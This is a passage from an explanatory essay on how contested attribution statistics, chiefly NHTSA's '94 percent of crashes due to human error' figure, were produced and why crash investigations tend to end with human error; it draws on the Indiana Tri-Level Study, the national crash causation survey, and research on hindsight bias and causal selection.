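# How contested attribution statistics like "94 percent human error" shape technology risk debates

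## What does it mean to say that a share of accidents had one cause?

An attribution statistic gives the share of events, such as crashes or incidents, that somebody attributes to one kind of cause. The best-known example is "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error". The wording comes from *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a web page on self-driving cars from the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Officials, companies and campaigners use such figures to argue about where a danger comes from and, usually at the same time, what to do about it.

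The words "due to" are ambiguous. The sentence could mean that human error played some part in 94 crashes out of 100. The figure would then be an involvement share, the share of events in which a factor played a part. Several factors can play a part in the same crash, so involvement shares for different factors can add up to more than 100 percent. The sentence could also mean that investigators had to put every crash under exactly one heading and put 94 out of 100 under the driver. The figure would then be a one-code share, and the shares of all the headings must add up to 100 percent. Or the sentence could be a forecast that 94 crashes in 100 would not happen if human error went away. The figure would then be a preventable fraction, the share of events that would not happen if a factor disappeared or if something specified took its place.

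All of these versions of the 94 percent figure have been published. *Greater Road Safety*, a page from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US car industry's trade association, words the figure as an involvement share, calling driver behavior or error "a factor in 94 percent of crashes". The figure comes from a NHTSA fact sheet, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which reports a one-code share. Investigators gave each crash a single "critical reason", and NHTSA put the vehicle's and the environment's shares at about 2 percent each. In NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016) to a symposium on automated vehicles, the speaker turned the 94 percent into a preventable fraction, describing a world where "we could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes".

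### But-for causes, and factors that were merely there

The usual test of whether a factor played a part is whether it was a but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the event would not have happened, all else being equal. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The court's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure can be a but-for cause of the whole collision, not half of it, because the collision would not have happened if either failure had been avoided.

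Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, use much the same idea. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case of disease as something that was necessary for the case to occur when it did, if other conditions stayed fixed. They give the example of a light switch, which people think of as what makes the light go on, although the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb.

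The but-for test fails when two factors are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose a driver falls asleep and never touches the brake, in a car whose brakes have failed completely. Neither waking the driver nor repairing the brakes would alone have prevented the crash, so by the test neither fault caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats such cases as a standard exception: where two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm alone, Anglo-American courts hold both liable. Preventable fractions can also be misleadingly low in these cases, because each fix alone prevents nothing even though both together would prevent the crash.

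Nobody can rerun a crash with one thing changed, so investigators often record only that a factor was present, which is weaker than showing it was a but-for cause. The US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, did this in a large survey of truck crashes. Its *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006) includes a model case in which an SUV turns left at a stoplight and an oncoming wrecker hits it. The single critical reason is that the SUV's driver did not look properly. The associated factors are alcohol and fatigue for the SUV's driver, hurry and a conversation with a passenger for the wrecker's driver, and a defective tail light on the wrecker. The tail light can hardly have mattered to someone facing the wrecker's front, but the coders list it because they don't judge whether a factor had anything to do with the crash.

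The two ways of coding give very different impressions of how much the condition of trucks matters. FMCSA estimated that 141,000 large trucks were in crashes with deaths or injuries during the study period. Investigators assigned the critical reason to 77,000 of those trucks. The reason was a vehicle failure for 8,000 trucks, which is 10 percent of those assigned a critical reason and about 6 percent of all the trucks. Yet brake problems alone were present in 41,000 trucks, or 29 percent of the total. A truck can have more than one associated factor, so the four most common (brake problems, interrupted traffic flow, prescription drug use and driving too fast for conditions) add up to 107 percent. These figures don't show how many crashes good brakes would have prevented. Some trucks with bad brakes would have crashed with perfect ones, and FMCSA warned against treating any of its codes, taken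 alone, as the cause of a crash.

### A wet road

In an invented example, cars with good tires crash once per 10,000 trips on a wet road at a safe speed and 3 times per 10,000 when speeding. With bald tires, the rates are 2 at a safe speed and 10 when speeding. The trips are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which a crash could have happened.

Suppose drivers who speed on bald tires crash 10 times in 10,000 trips. If they slowed down but kept the bald tires, they would crash 2 times, so the preventable fraction for speeding is 80 percent. If they replaced the tires but kept speeding, they would crash 3 times, so the preventable fraction for bald tires is 70 percent. The two fractions add up to 150 percent, but making both changes would prevent 9 of the 10 crashes.

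Preventing speeding would avoid 8 of the ten crashes and replacing bald tires would avoid 7, which adds up to more than ten because some crashes are counted twice. One crash would happen regardless, 2 result from speeding alone, and 1 results from bald tires alone. The other 6 require both speeding and bald tires, so either remedy would prevent them and they are included in both the 8 and the 7. Subtracting them once gives 8 + 7 − 6 = 9, the number of crashes that the two remedies together would prevent.

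(That split assumes that neither fault ever protects anyone, and that there is no crash for which either fault would have been enough by itself. If there were one of those, 7 crashes would need both faults, and the crash rates would look exactly the same. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, make the general point that one pattern of rates in a population can come from quite different mixtures of individual cases. The 80 and the 70 percent stand either way.)

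Suppose an investigator can record only one cause code per accident. All ten drivers were speeding, so the investigator writes "driver" ten times, which puts the driver's share at 100 percent and the vehicle's at zero. A colleague who checks the tires first could write "vehicle" ten times and be just as accurate, because all ten cars also had bald tires. If the form allowed every factor present to be recorded, speeding and bald tires would each have a share of 100 percent.

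All three numbers are correct. Slower driving on the same tires would prevent 80 percent of the crashes, new tires at the same speed would prevent 70 percent, and all ten forms list "driver." But it is a mistake to add the 80 to the 70 as if they were shares of one total. It is also a mistake to take the 100 percent from the forms to mean that careful driving would prevent every crash, because two of the ten would still happen.

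Real roads carry all four kinds of trip at once, and the mix matters as well. Suppose 100,000 wet trips divide up like this:

| Kind of trip | Trips | Crashes per 10,000 trips | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tires, safe speed | 60,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Good tires, speeding | 20,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Bald tires, safe speed | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Bald tires, speeding | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| All trips | 100,000 | | 24 |

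Speeding is present in 16 of the 24 crashes, or 67 percent. The preventable fraction is the share of current crashes that a change would prevent. If everyone slowed down, 12 crashes would remain, so the preventable fraction is (24 − 12) / 24, or 50 percent. It is lower than 67 percent because 4 of the speeding drivers' crashes would have happened at a safe speed too. The one-code share depends on investigators' habits. For the same 24 crashes, the driver's share is 67 percent if they write "driver" whenever they find speeding, but 25 percent if they write "vehicle" whenever they find bald tires.

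Crash reports alone cannot yield the 50 percent, because they leave out trips that ended safely. In the table, drivers speed on 30 percent of trips and in 67 percent of crashes, and that gap is the sign that speeding is dangerous. If they also sped on 67 percent of trips, the crash figure would be no sign of danger. For the same reason, we cannot conclude much from FMCSA's finding that 26 percent of the truck drivers in its crashes were taking prescription drugs unless we know what share of truck drivers take them on days without a crash.

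The fraction of crashes that removing a factor would prevent also depends on what other factors are present. Among speeding drivers with good tires, slowing down prevents 2 crashes in 3. Among those with bald tires, it prevents 8 in 10. A law that got bald tires off the road would therefore shrink the share of crashes that slower driving could prevent, even if no driver slowed down. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it acts with are.

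### Why the remainder means nothing

Public health researchers have accepted for decades that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. Using hypothetical rates much like those in the wet road example, Rothman and Greenland attribute 75 percent of head and neck cancers among people who both smoke and drink to smoking, and 67 percent to drinking. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* estimates the effect of each risk by setting it to its least harmful level and leaving the others unchanged, and notes that the results for cardiovascular disease can total more than 100 percent. In *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the shares for lung cancer add up to 133 percent and those for ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, to almost 270 percent.

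Such shares can add up to more than 100 percent, so subtracting one from 100 does not give the share due to other causes. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to people's work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancer, so work could not account for 40 percent. That figure may well have been too high, but the critics' argument could not show it, because a worker's cancer can require both asbestos and smoking, and so count toward both shares. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) makes the same point, noting that if two risk factors account for 50 and 30 percent of deaths, it does not follow that 20 percent are unexplained.

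If human error accounts for 94 percent of crashes, roads, vehicles and weather account for the other 6 percent only if each crash was assigned a single cause. Even then, the 6 percent describes how investigators filled in forms. Better roads might still prevent a large part of the crashes recorded as the driver's error.

### What a debate about a technology needs to know

An involvement share helps a safety engineer see what was present and so where to look, while a one-code share only summarizes what is in the files. Neither is much help to someone deciding whether to allow, fund or require a new machine, who needs to know what share of crashes would not happen with the machine in use. That share is a preventable fraction, and calculating it requires specifying the replacement. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a study of smoking in Canada,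 defines its fraction as the reduction in disease or death if exposure fell to a stated alternative level and everything else stayed the same. The alternative is often easy to state for tobacco, since people can simply not smoke. "No human error" is harder to specify as an alternative, because somebody or something still has to drive the car.

In the example of 10,000 trips with bald tires and speeding, a machine that never speeds and makes no mistakes would cut the 10 crashes to 2. If it also caused 3 crashes by misreading the wet road, 5 would remain, and the preventable fraction would drop from 80 to 50 percent. A machine that would not start a trip on bald tires, and made no new mistakes, would prevent 90 percent. In each case, the investigators' forms list "driver" for all 10 original crashes, so the share of crashes assigned to a single code is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the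 share automation could prevent.

The loose version of the claim has some merit. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith cited several studies for the statement that human error causes some ninety percent of crashes "at least in part", and called it a good place to start a discussion of automation. If human error contributed to only a tenth of crashes, replacing drivers would be a much less interesting idea. But Smith added that the discussion should not end there, partly because automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer. In *Crash causation and prevention*, the road safety researcher Hauer (2020) likewise holds that the frequency of a cause matters for judging how promising a remedy is, but he uses the term "quasi-finding" for the result that road users were a cause of almost all crashes.

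Part of the reason for caution is that "human" can be defined broadly or narrowly. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), an interview with the head of the US agency that investigates transport disasters, the interviewer mentioned hearing some safety advocates blame humans for 100 percent of crashes, counting engineers, carmakers and policymakers, while others put the figure at zero because the problems are systemic. Both groups could agree about what happened in every crash. Rothman and Greenland found the same problem in medicine, where "environment" can mean everything that is not genetic. Under that definition, the environment plays a part in 100 percent of cases of any disease, which is true but doesn't help a doctor decide what to change.

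People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence also quote percentages for the causes of harm. An AI incident, like a crash, can have several but-for causes, but the form for recording it may have room for only one. It therefore matters whether a percentage counts the incidents in which a factor was present, those in which someone recorded it as the cause, or those that a particular remedy would have prevented.

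## How was the 94 percent figure produced?

The 94 percent figure comes from a national survey for which NHTSA sent researchers to the scenes of thousands of American crashes between 2005 and 2007. They normally recorded one "critical reason" per crash, and in about 94 percent of crashes that reason concerned the driver. Three decades earlier, a team at Indiana University had listed as many causes per crash as it could find, and it found a human one in 92.6 percent. Because the two teams counted different things, the closeness of these figures doesn't show that the survey confirmed the older study. Their other figures are far apart. The Indiana team found environmental causes (mostly roads and weather) in 34 percent of crashes and vehicle causes in 13 percent, while the national survey recorded 2 percent for each.

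### Indiana: as many causes as the team could find

NHTSA paid for the Indiana study too. *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977) covers crashes in one Indiana county, Monroe, between 1971 and 1975. Its three levels differ in detail. At the lowest level, the team collected 13,568 police reports. At the second, technicians followed the police radio and drove to 2,258 crashes, where they interviewed the drivers, looked over the vehicles and measured skid marks. At the highest, a group of specialists examined 420 of those crashes again. A psychologist or sociologist interviewed the drivers at length, an automotive engineer inspected the cars in the institute's garage, and a reconstruction expert worked out speeds and paths.

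The specialists then met, and each listed causes before hearing the others' lists. They counted something as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it (the but-for test). They formally made an exception for two failures that could each have caused the crash alone, but they doubted they had ever seen such a case.

In one of the team's examples, a driver in heavy traffic notices too late that the car ahead has stopped, brakes, and skids into it. An inspection finds that only the rear brakes work. Under the test, the brake fault is a cause if even the weakest acceptable set of four brakes would have stopped the car several feet short. If the car would still have hit, but more slowly, the fault only made the crash worse. The team could list as many causes as it found, so the driver's inattention could also be a cause of the same crash.

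The specialists also rated their confidence in each cause. "Certain" was meant to correspond to about 95 percent confidence and "probable" to about 80 percent, while "possible" covered everything from 20 to 80 percent. The human share depends heavily on which ratings count:

| Share of the 420 crashes with a factor of this kind | Certain | Certain or probable | Certain, probable or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
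| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Environmental | 12.4% | 33.8% | 46.0% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% | 25.2% |

(The last two columns also include factors that only made a crash worse. For the human share this makes almost no difference: without them, the 92.6 would be 92.4.)

A crash can involve more than one factor, so the middle column adds up to 139 percent. The famous figure, 92.6 percent, uses "probable" as its cutoff, but nothing in the data makes that the right cutoff. In 20 percent of crashes the specialists were not certain of any cause, so the 70.7 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 29 percent of crashes were free of human error.

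The ratio of human to vehicle factors also depends on how certain a cause must be to count. Human factors appear about 16 times as often as vehicle factors when only certain causes count, about 7 times as often when probable causes are included, and about 4 times as often when possible causes are included too. A faulty brake is harder to confirm as a cause than the error of a driver who admits to looking the wrong way, and it is also harder to rule out.

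More than a third of the crashes with a human cause also had a cause in the road, the weather or a vehicle. Treat and colleagues found human factors alone in 57.1 percent of the 420 crashes, counting certain and probable ratings together. Another 26.4 percent had human and environmental factors, 6.2 percent human and vehicle factors, and 2.9 percent all three.

The most common human errors were "improper lookout" (23.1 percent of crashes), excessive speed (16.9), inattention (15.0) and "improper evasive action" (13.3). When the team reviewed 46 drivers who had not looked out properly, it found that something had blocked the view of 18 of them. "Improper evasive action" most often meant failing to steer out of the way, so a driver could be counted as a cause of a crash for failing to avoid it.

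### The Indiana team's own doubts

Treat and colleagues concluded that human errors, alone or combined with environmental deficiencies, accounted for the vast majority of accidents. But they also devoted several pages to the weaknesses of their method, some of which affect how much the 92.6 percent figure can prove.

The team described its choice of standards for judging deficiencies as "somewhat arbitrary". It compared drivers with an alert, sober person who drives defensively, vehicles with what manufacturers were then building, and the environment with good visibility and clear, dry roads. The team wrote that it would have listed many more vehicle causes if the standard car had come with antilock brakes that a radar could apply. For example, if a daydreaming driver ran into the back of a stopped car, the missing radar brake would then have been a defect and perhaps a cause, whereas by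 the standard of the 1970s the car had nothing wrong with it. The vehicle share therefore depends partly on what people expect of a car in a given year.

The team also worried about hindsight. They cited experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how a case had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, and mostly did not notice that the knowledge had influenced them. An investigator who knows that two cars collided may likewise overestimate the chance that a glance to the left would have prevented the crash. Treat and colleagues concluded that removing a factor found in a certain percentage of accidents would not necessarily prevent that percentage of them.

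Much of the evidence for human causes also came from what drivers said, which was often the only evidence of inattention. People forget the last seconds before a crash and fill the gap with a story that suits their idea of themselves as drivers. The wording of a question can also change what they remember. The team cited an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, who showed people a film of a collision and asked about broken glass, though the film showed none. Viewers were more likely to say they had seen some when the cars were described as having "smashed into" each other than when they were described as having "hit" each other.

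The team had no outside check on its verdicts, because nobody had a better method to compare them with, but it did run some smaller tests of its own. For 36 accidents, the specialists estimated the probability that a factor had existed and the probability that the accident would not have happened without it. Multiplying the two gave a median of 0.90 for causes they had called certain, 0.73 for probable ones and 0.42 for possible ones. The first two are somewhat lower than the 95 and 80 percent that "certain" and "probable" were supposed to mean. More reassuringly, the engineers did not give significantly more weight than their colleagues to vehicle faults, nor did the psychologists to human ones.

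A comparison of technicians and specialists on 219 of the same accidents produced worse results. It roughly tested inter-rater agreement, which is how often people who code the same cases independently choose the same categories. The specialists could read the technicians' reports, so they were not fully independent. Treat and colleagues put the agreement rate at 24 percent across all specific causes and 30 percent for drivers' direct errors. In most disagreements, the technicians had missed something that the specialists listed. When both teams noticed the same problem but labeled it differently, they almost always chose labels from the same broad class, such as driver errors or vehicle faults.

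This explains how the technicians and the specialists could reach nearly the same overall human share, 90.3 and 92.6 percent, even though they often disagreed on the details. One investigator can write "inattention" and another "excessive speed", and the crash counts as human either way. The total is fairly stable because the category is so broad, but that breadth also means the total gives little information about what drivers did wrong.

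Monroe County was also unrepresentative of the United States. It has a large university, and the share of its licensed drivers who were 20 to 24 years old was almost 12 percentage points above the national share. It had no multilane limited-access highway. Until February 1974 the technicians worked only ten hours a day, so they saw too few night crashes and drunk drivers. The specialists could examine only the crashes of motorists who agreed to cooperate.

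Treat and colleagues' most important practical warning was that the best remedy for a human cause may well be a change to the vehicle or the road. For inattention, they suggested radar warnings, automatic braking and better brake lights. They added that their tables could not, by themselves, show where to concentrate safety efforts. They thus expressly ruled out inferring from "93 percent human" that drivers should be trained or replaced.

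### The national survey: normally one reason per crash

By 2005 NHTSA regarded the Indiana data as seriously outdated, and Congress authorized a new survey. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, covers 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007.

To be included, a crash had to happen between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had to be sent, and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle had to need towing because of damage. The police and at least one of the vehicles also had to be there when the researcher arrived. *Sampling Design Used in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) explains that some of these limits were practical. Researchers in 24 areas listened for ambulance calls and had to reach the scene before it was cleared.

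NHTSA then weighted each crash so that the sample would represent the country. Each weight was the approximate number of crashes nationwide that the sampled crash stood for, and in the first year the weights ranged from 6.2 to 6,402.

The survey does not cover minor bumps or crashes in the small hours, but many of the crashes it does cover were not severe. Singh (2008), in *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Data Book*, gives the worst injury that police reported in each crash. After weighting, 1.9 percent of the crashes killed someone, and in 52 percent the worst injury was either "possible" or none. NHTSA's later phrase "serious crashes" includes all of these.

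At the scene, the researchers interviewed drivers and witnesses and recorded about 600 items of information. To describe the sequence of events, NHTSA used a scheme that K. Perchonok of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had proposed in 1972, which treats a crash as a simple chain of events. The researchers first recorded what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as going straight or rounding a curve. They then recorded the "critical pre-crash event", which made the collision unavoidable, such as crossing a lane line. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event, and NHTSA describes it as "often the last failure in the causal chain". Researchers could assign it to a driver, a vehicle, the road or the weather, but they normally assigned only one per crash.

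Everything else went into a list of associated factors. As in the truck survey, researchers recorded these factors without judging whether they had contributed.

Preferring the last failure makes the driver the likely answer, whatever else is wrong. A tire wears down over months and a badly designed junction may exist for decades, but the driver's last decision comes seconds before the impact. Unless something breaks suddenly or the driver has no chance to react, some human act or omission will usually be closer in time to the crash than any defect.

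### Seven crashes and their codes

NHTSA printed seven case examples to show how the coding worked. Researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in six of them.

The most revealing case involves a pickup truck on an urban highway in the rain. The driver was in the center lane and wanted to pass a minivan on her left. The road curved and had begun to climb when she shifted down and accelerated, felt the rear of the truck "slip", and lost control. The truck spun across in front of the minivan, hit the concrete barrier, bounced back and struck the minivan's door. The truck's rear tires had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researcher listed the tires and the wet road as associated factors but recorded the critical reason as a driver decision error, "too fast for conditions".

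NHTSA chose this crash to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the statistics count it only under drivers. The Indiana specialists would have asked whether the truck would have held the road at that speed with decent tires. If so, they could have listed both the tires and the speed as causes. The case description doesn't include enough information to answer that question, and the survey's researchers did not have to answer it. Whether a speed is "too fast for conditions" also depends partly on the vehicle, because a speed that is too fast on bald tires may be safe on new ones.

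In two other cases, the driver's view was impaired. In one, a woman turned left at night across the path of an oncoming car that she could not see properly because of headlight glare. The researcher coded a misjudgment of the gap or of the other car's speed. In the other, a 73-year-old woman turned left while a truck hid an approaching station wagon, and the critical reason was that she "turned with obstructed view". The researchers could have chosen the survey's environmental codes for glare and view obstructions instead.

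The hidden stop sign case is the only one of the seven with an environmental code. A woman driving home from work on a route she did not know well came to a junction where leaves and branches completely covered the stop sign. She said she looked for a sign or signal, saw none and drove on. Her car hit the side of an SUV. The researcher assigned the critical reason to the road, as a defective sign, and listed her unfamiliarity with the route and her inattention (she was thinking about an appointment) as associated factors.

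This case may differ from that of the woman behind the truck because a driver can tell when a truck is blocking her view, and can wait, but cannot tell that a tree is hiding a sign. That distinction is reasonable for judging who was careless, but it is less useful to an engineer, who could have prevented one crash by cutting back some branches and perhaps the other by giving left turns their own signal. Problems with signs or signals, such as the hidden sign, were the critical reason in only 5 of the 5,471 crashes.

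In the remaining cases, a driver looking at his phone rear-ended a truck, a 16-year-old getting directions on her phone turned left into a pickup's path, and an SUV rolled over on a rainy expressway. Distraction is a natural code for the two phone cases. The SUV crash was again coded "too fast for conditions", with nine associated factors, including fatigue, family worries, a wet road, an unfamiliar vehicle and four-wheel drive that the driver had left switched off.

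The totals for the whole survey show the same gap between what researchers saw and what they coded as the critical reason. They noted a tire or wheel deficiency on 526 vehicles, but made tires or wheels the critical reason in 56 crashes. They noted a wet, slick or otherwise poor road surface for 1,148 vehicles, and made slick roads the critical reason in 58 crashes. As with the brakes in the truck survey, nobody applied a but-for test, so the survey doesn't show how many of the crashes would have happened without the deficient tires or poor road surfaces.

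The driver category also includes events that few people would call errors. In 133 crashes, the critical reason was a heart attack or other physical impairment, which NHTSA classified as a "nonperformance error". That is more crashes than all vehicle failures combined (130) and almost as many as all road, weather and glare problems (135). NHTSA classified another 371 crashes as "other/unknown driver error".

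### How 93 became 94

NHTSA's 2015 fact sheet reduced all this to four lines. The table below sets its figures beside the number of crashes that researchers actually investigated:

| Critical reason assigned to | Crashes investigated | Share of those crashes | National estimate (2015) | Share printed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5,096 | 93.1% | 2,046,000 | 94% |
| Vehicle | 130 | 2.4% | 44,000 | 2% |
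| Environment | 135 | 2.5% | 52,000 | 2% |
| Unknown | 110 | 2.0% | 47,000 | 2% |
| Total | 5,471 | 100% | 2,189,000 | 100% |

The printed 94 is slightly too high. Singh gives the weighted total as 2,188,970, and any driver count that rounds to 2,046,000 is just under 93.5 percent of that, which rounds to 93. The estimates in the 2008 report come to 93.3 percent. The fact sheet doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps somebody rounded twice, first to 93.5 and then to 94, or wanted the column to add up to 100, since 93, 2, 2 and 2 make 99.

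Half a point is small next to the margin of error, which NHTSA put at 2.2 points either way. But that margin accounts only for chance in which crashes were sampled, not for how they were coded, such as the choice of "driver" rather than "vehicle" for the pickup.

In the fact sheet, NHTSA wrote that a critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of ..." and that it does not assign fault to the driver, the vehicle or the environment. The report to Congress had said much the same several times and added that the choice of a critical reason can be subjective.

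In a less well-known part of the fact sheet, NHTSA acknowledged that researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and mainly inferred vehicle problems from what they could see from outside. They therefore cited mostly visible parts, such as tires, and the agency warned that its figures might not represent the role of internal faults.

The Indiana team had already measured how much an external inspection can miss. Its technicians, who had little time and no garage, rarely noticed low tire pressure or brakes that pulled to one side. The specialists listed unbalanced brakes as a certain or probable factor in 1.9 percent of the crashes they investigated, and the technicians in 0.3 percent of theirs. When possible factors were included, the specialists cited vehicle factors in 25.2 percent of their crashes and the technicians in 14.7 percent.

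Better inspections in the national survey would surely have found more defects, but they might not have raised the vehicles' 2 percent by much. A defect counted toward that figure only if it replaced the driver's error as the one critical reason for the crash. The researcher did find the pickup's bald tires, but the driver's error remained the critical reason.

The Indiana data allow a rough estimate of how a one-reason rule affects the share of crashes attributed to each cause. If the specialists could have named only one certain or probable cause per crash, and had chosen the human one whenever there was one, the human share would have stayed at 92.6 percent. The environmental share would have fallen from 33.8 percent to at most 4.5 percent, and the vehicle share from 12.6 percent to at most 3.6 percent. These shares are close to the national survey's 94 percent human, 2 percent environmental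 and 2 percent vehicle, so the drop in the environmental share between the two studies does not necessarily mean that roads improved. If the specialists had instead chosen the road or the vehicle whenever they could, the human share of the same 420 crashes would have been 57.1 percent.

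## Why do accident investigations so often end with human error?

An investigator can always ask "why" once more. The pickup in the national crash survey spun because its driver accelerated on a wet curve. Better tires might have held the road, and perhaps somebody had put off replacing the old ones for lack of money. Each step may be a but-for cause, and there is no basis in the physics of the crash for singling one out, so the investigator has to choose where to stop. Psychologists, philosophers and safety researchers have given several reasons why investigators tend to stop at the person closest to the accident. Similar findings have come from factories and hospitals, so the American survey's coding rules can't be the whole explanation.

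### Stopping where a remedy is known

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that inquiries typically identify the "root cause" as an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), he attributed this to an unstated stop rule. Investigators trace events backward until they run out of information or reach something familiar and abnormal that would explain the accident and that they know how to fix.

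A driver's mistake usually satisfies this rule early in an investigation. Driving too fast in the rain, for example, is a familiar mistake with an obvious remedy. A researcher at the roadside is much less likely to find out why a car's tires were worn.

David Woods and Richard Cook, who study failures in complex systems, describe an even simpler stopping point in *Perspectives on Human Error*. Investigators stop at the nearest person or group who could have acted differently and changed the outcome. Such a person almost always exists. A driver could have slowed down, looked again or stayed at home, so investigators who stop there will attribute nearly every crash to a driver, including crashes that a better junction would have prevented.

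Which causes seem familiar presumably depends on the investigator's background, so automotive engineers might be expected to stop looking once they find a brake fault. The engineers on the Indiana team gave vehicle faults no significantly greater weight than their colleagues did, but they could list as many causes as they liked, so they never had to stop at one.

### Finding what the manual lists

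*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight treated accidents as the result of causes that combine along chains of events, and they generally covered human, technical, organizational and information factors. The paper concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions, and that those causes typically become the list of things to fix.

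A manual or form can raise the driver's share of the blame just by describing drivers' errors in more detail than anything else. If it never mentions delivery schedules, investigators are unlikely to report them as a cause. But Lundberg and colleagues compared manuals rather than investigators, so their study can't show how much a different manual would change the cause assigned to a given crash.

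Assumptions also change over time. According to *Safer Systems*, safety specialists in the 1970s mostly explained accidents by an uncontrolled release of energy, and from the 1980s onward they increasingly explained them by the human factor. People did not start making mistakes in 1980. (The chronology is also a little too neat, since experts on factory safety were already blaming workers in the 1920s.)

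### Knowing how it ended

Crash investigators know that the crash happened, and Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) is the classic test of how such knowledge affects judgment. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these four groups read a different ending, so three of the endings were false.

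Students who read that the British had won gave that outcome an average probability of 57.2 percent, compared with 33.8 percent among students who did not know the result. False reports also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent in the uninformed group. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

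Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points.

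An effect of this size could matter where a coding scheme has a threshold. The Indiana specialists had to be about 80 percent confident to call a cause "probable". If hindsight added 10.8 points to a judgment that would otherwise have been 70 percent, it would push a "possible" human cause into the famous 92.6 percent. (This is only an illustration, because Fischhoff's students judged the likelihood of outcomes, not causes.)

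Hindsight could in principle inflate the role of both the driver and the tires, but it probably inflates the driver's more, because investigators judge only the driver by what she should have foreseen. The safety researcher Dekker (2002) describes the investigator as a "retrospective outsider" who looks back on events that seem to lead to an inevitable outcome and points out where people went wrong.

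Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians. Their main test showed no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many settings, including medical diagnoses and labor disputes, so there is little doubt that it exists, but that doesn't mean it shifts a crash investigator's estimates by 10.8 points.

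### Picking the cause that broke a rule

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people reserve the word "cause" for something abnormal or a deliberate human act, and treat everything else as background. We say a spark caused a fire, and we don't mention the oxygen unless the fire broke out in a laboratory meant to keep oxygen out. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. In one of their examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while a world food authority blames the government for not building up reserves.

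Germund Hesslow's *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) explains such differences by the comparison each person has in mind. Suppose the pickup's driver had often driven in the rain on those tires. Accelerating on the curve then explains why she crashed that day and not on earlier ones, while the tires may explain why she crashed when other people accelerate there in the wet without crashing.

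In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe tested how rules affect judgments of cause. People read about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red one is not, but one day both do. People were more willing to say that the red wire caused the short circuit. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is sensible because the abnormal factor is often the best one to fix, as the red wire is here.

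On the roads, this habit raises the share of crashes attributed to drivers, because a driver who crashes has often broken a rule, while the road may meet every standard even if a different design would have prevented the crash. The survey's hidden stop sign fits the theory well, because signs are supposed to be visible and the researcher assigned the crash to the road. The pickup fits less well, because the researcher chose the driver even though the truck was also abnormal, with less tread on its rear tires than most US states require.

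*It's time to step it up* reports a similar pattern in health care, where investigations have consistently looked for causes in departures from the norm close to the event. A nurse skipping a check fits that description, but a years-long staff shortage on a ward does not, because it has become normal.

### Heinrich's 88 percent

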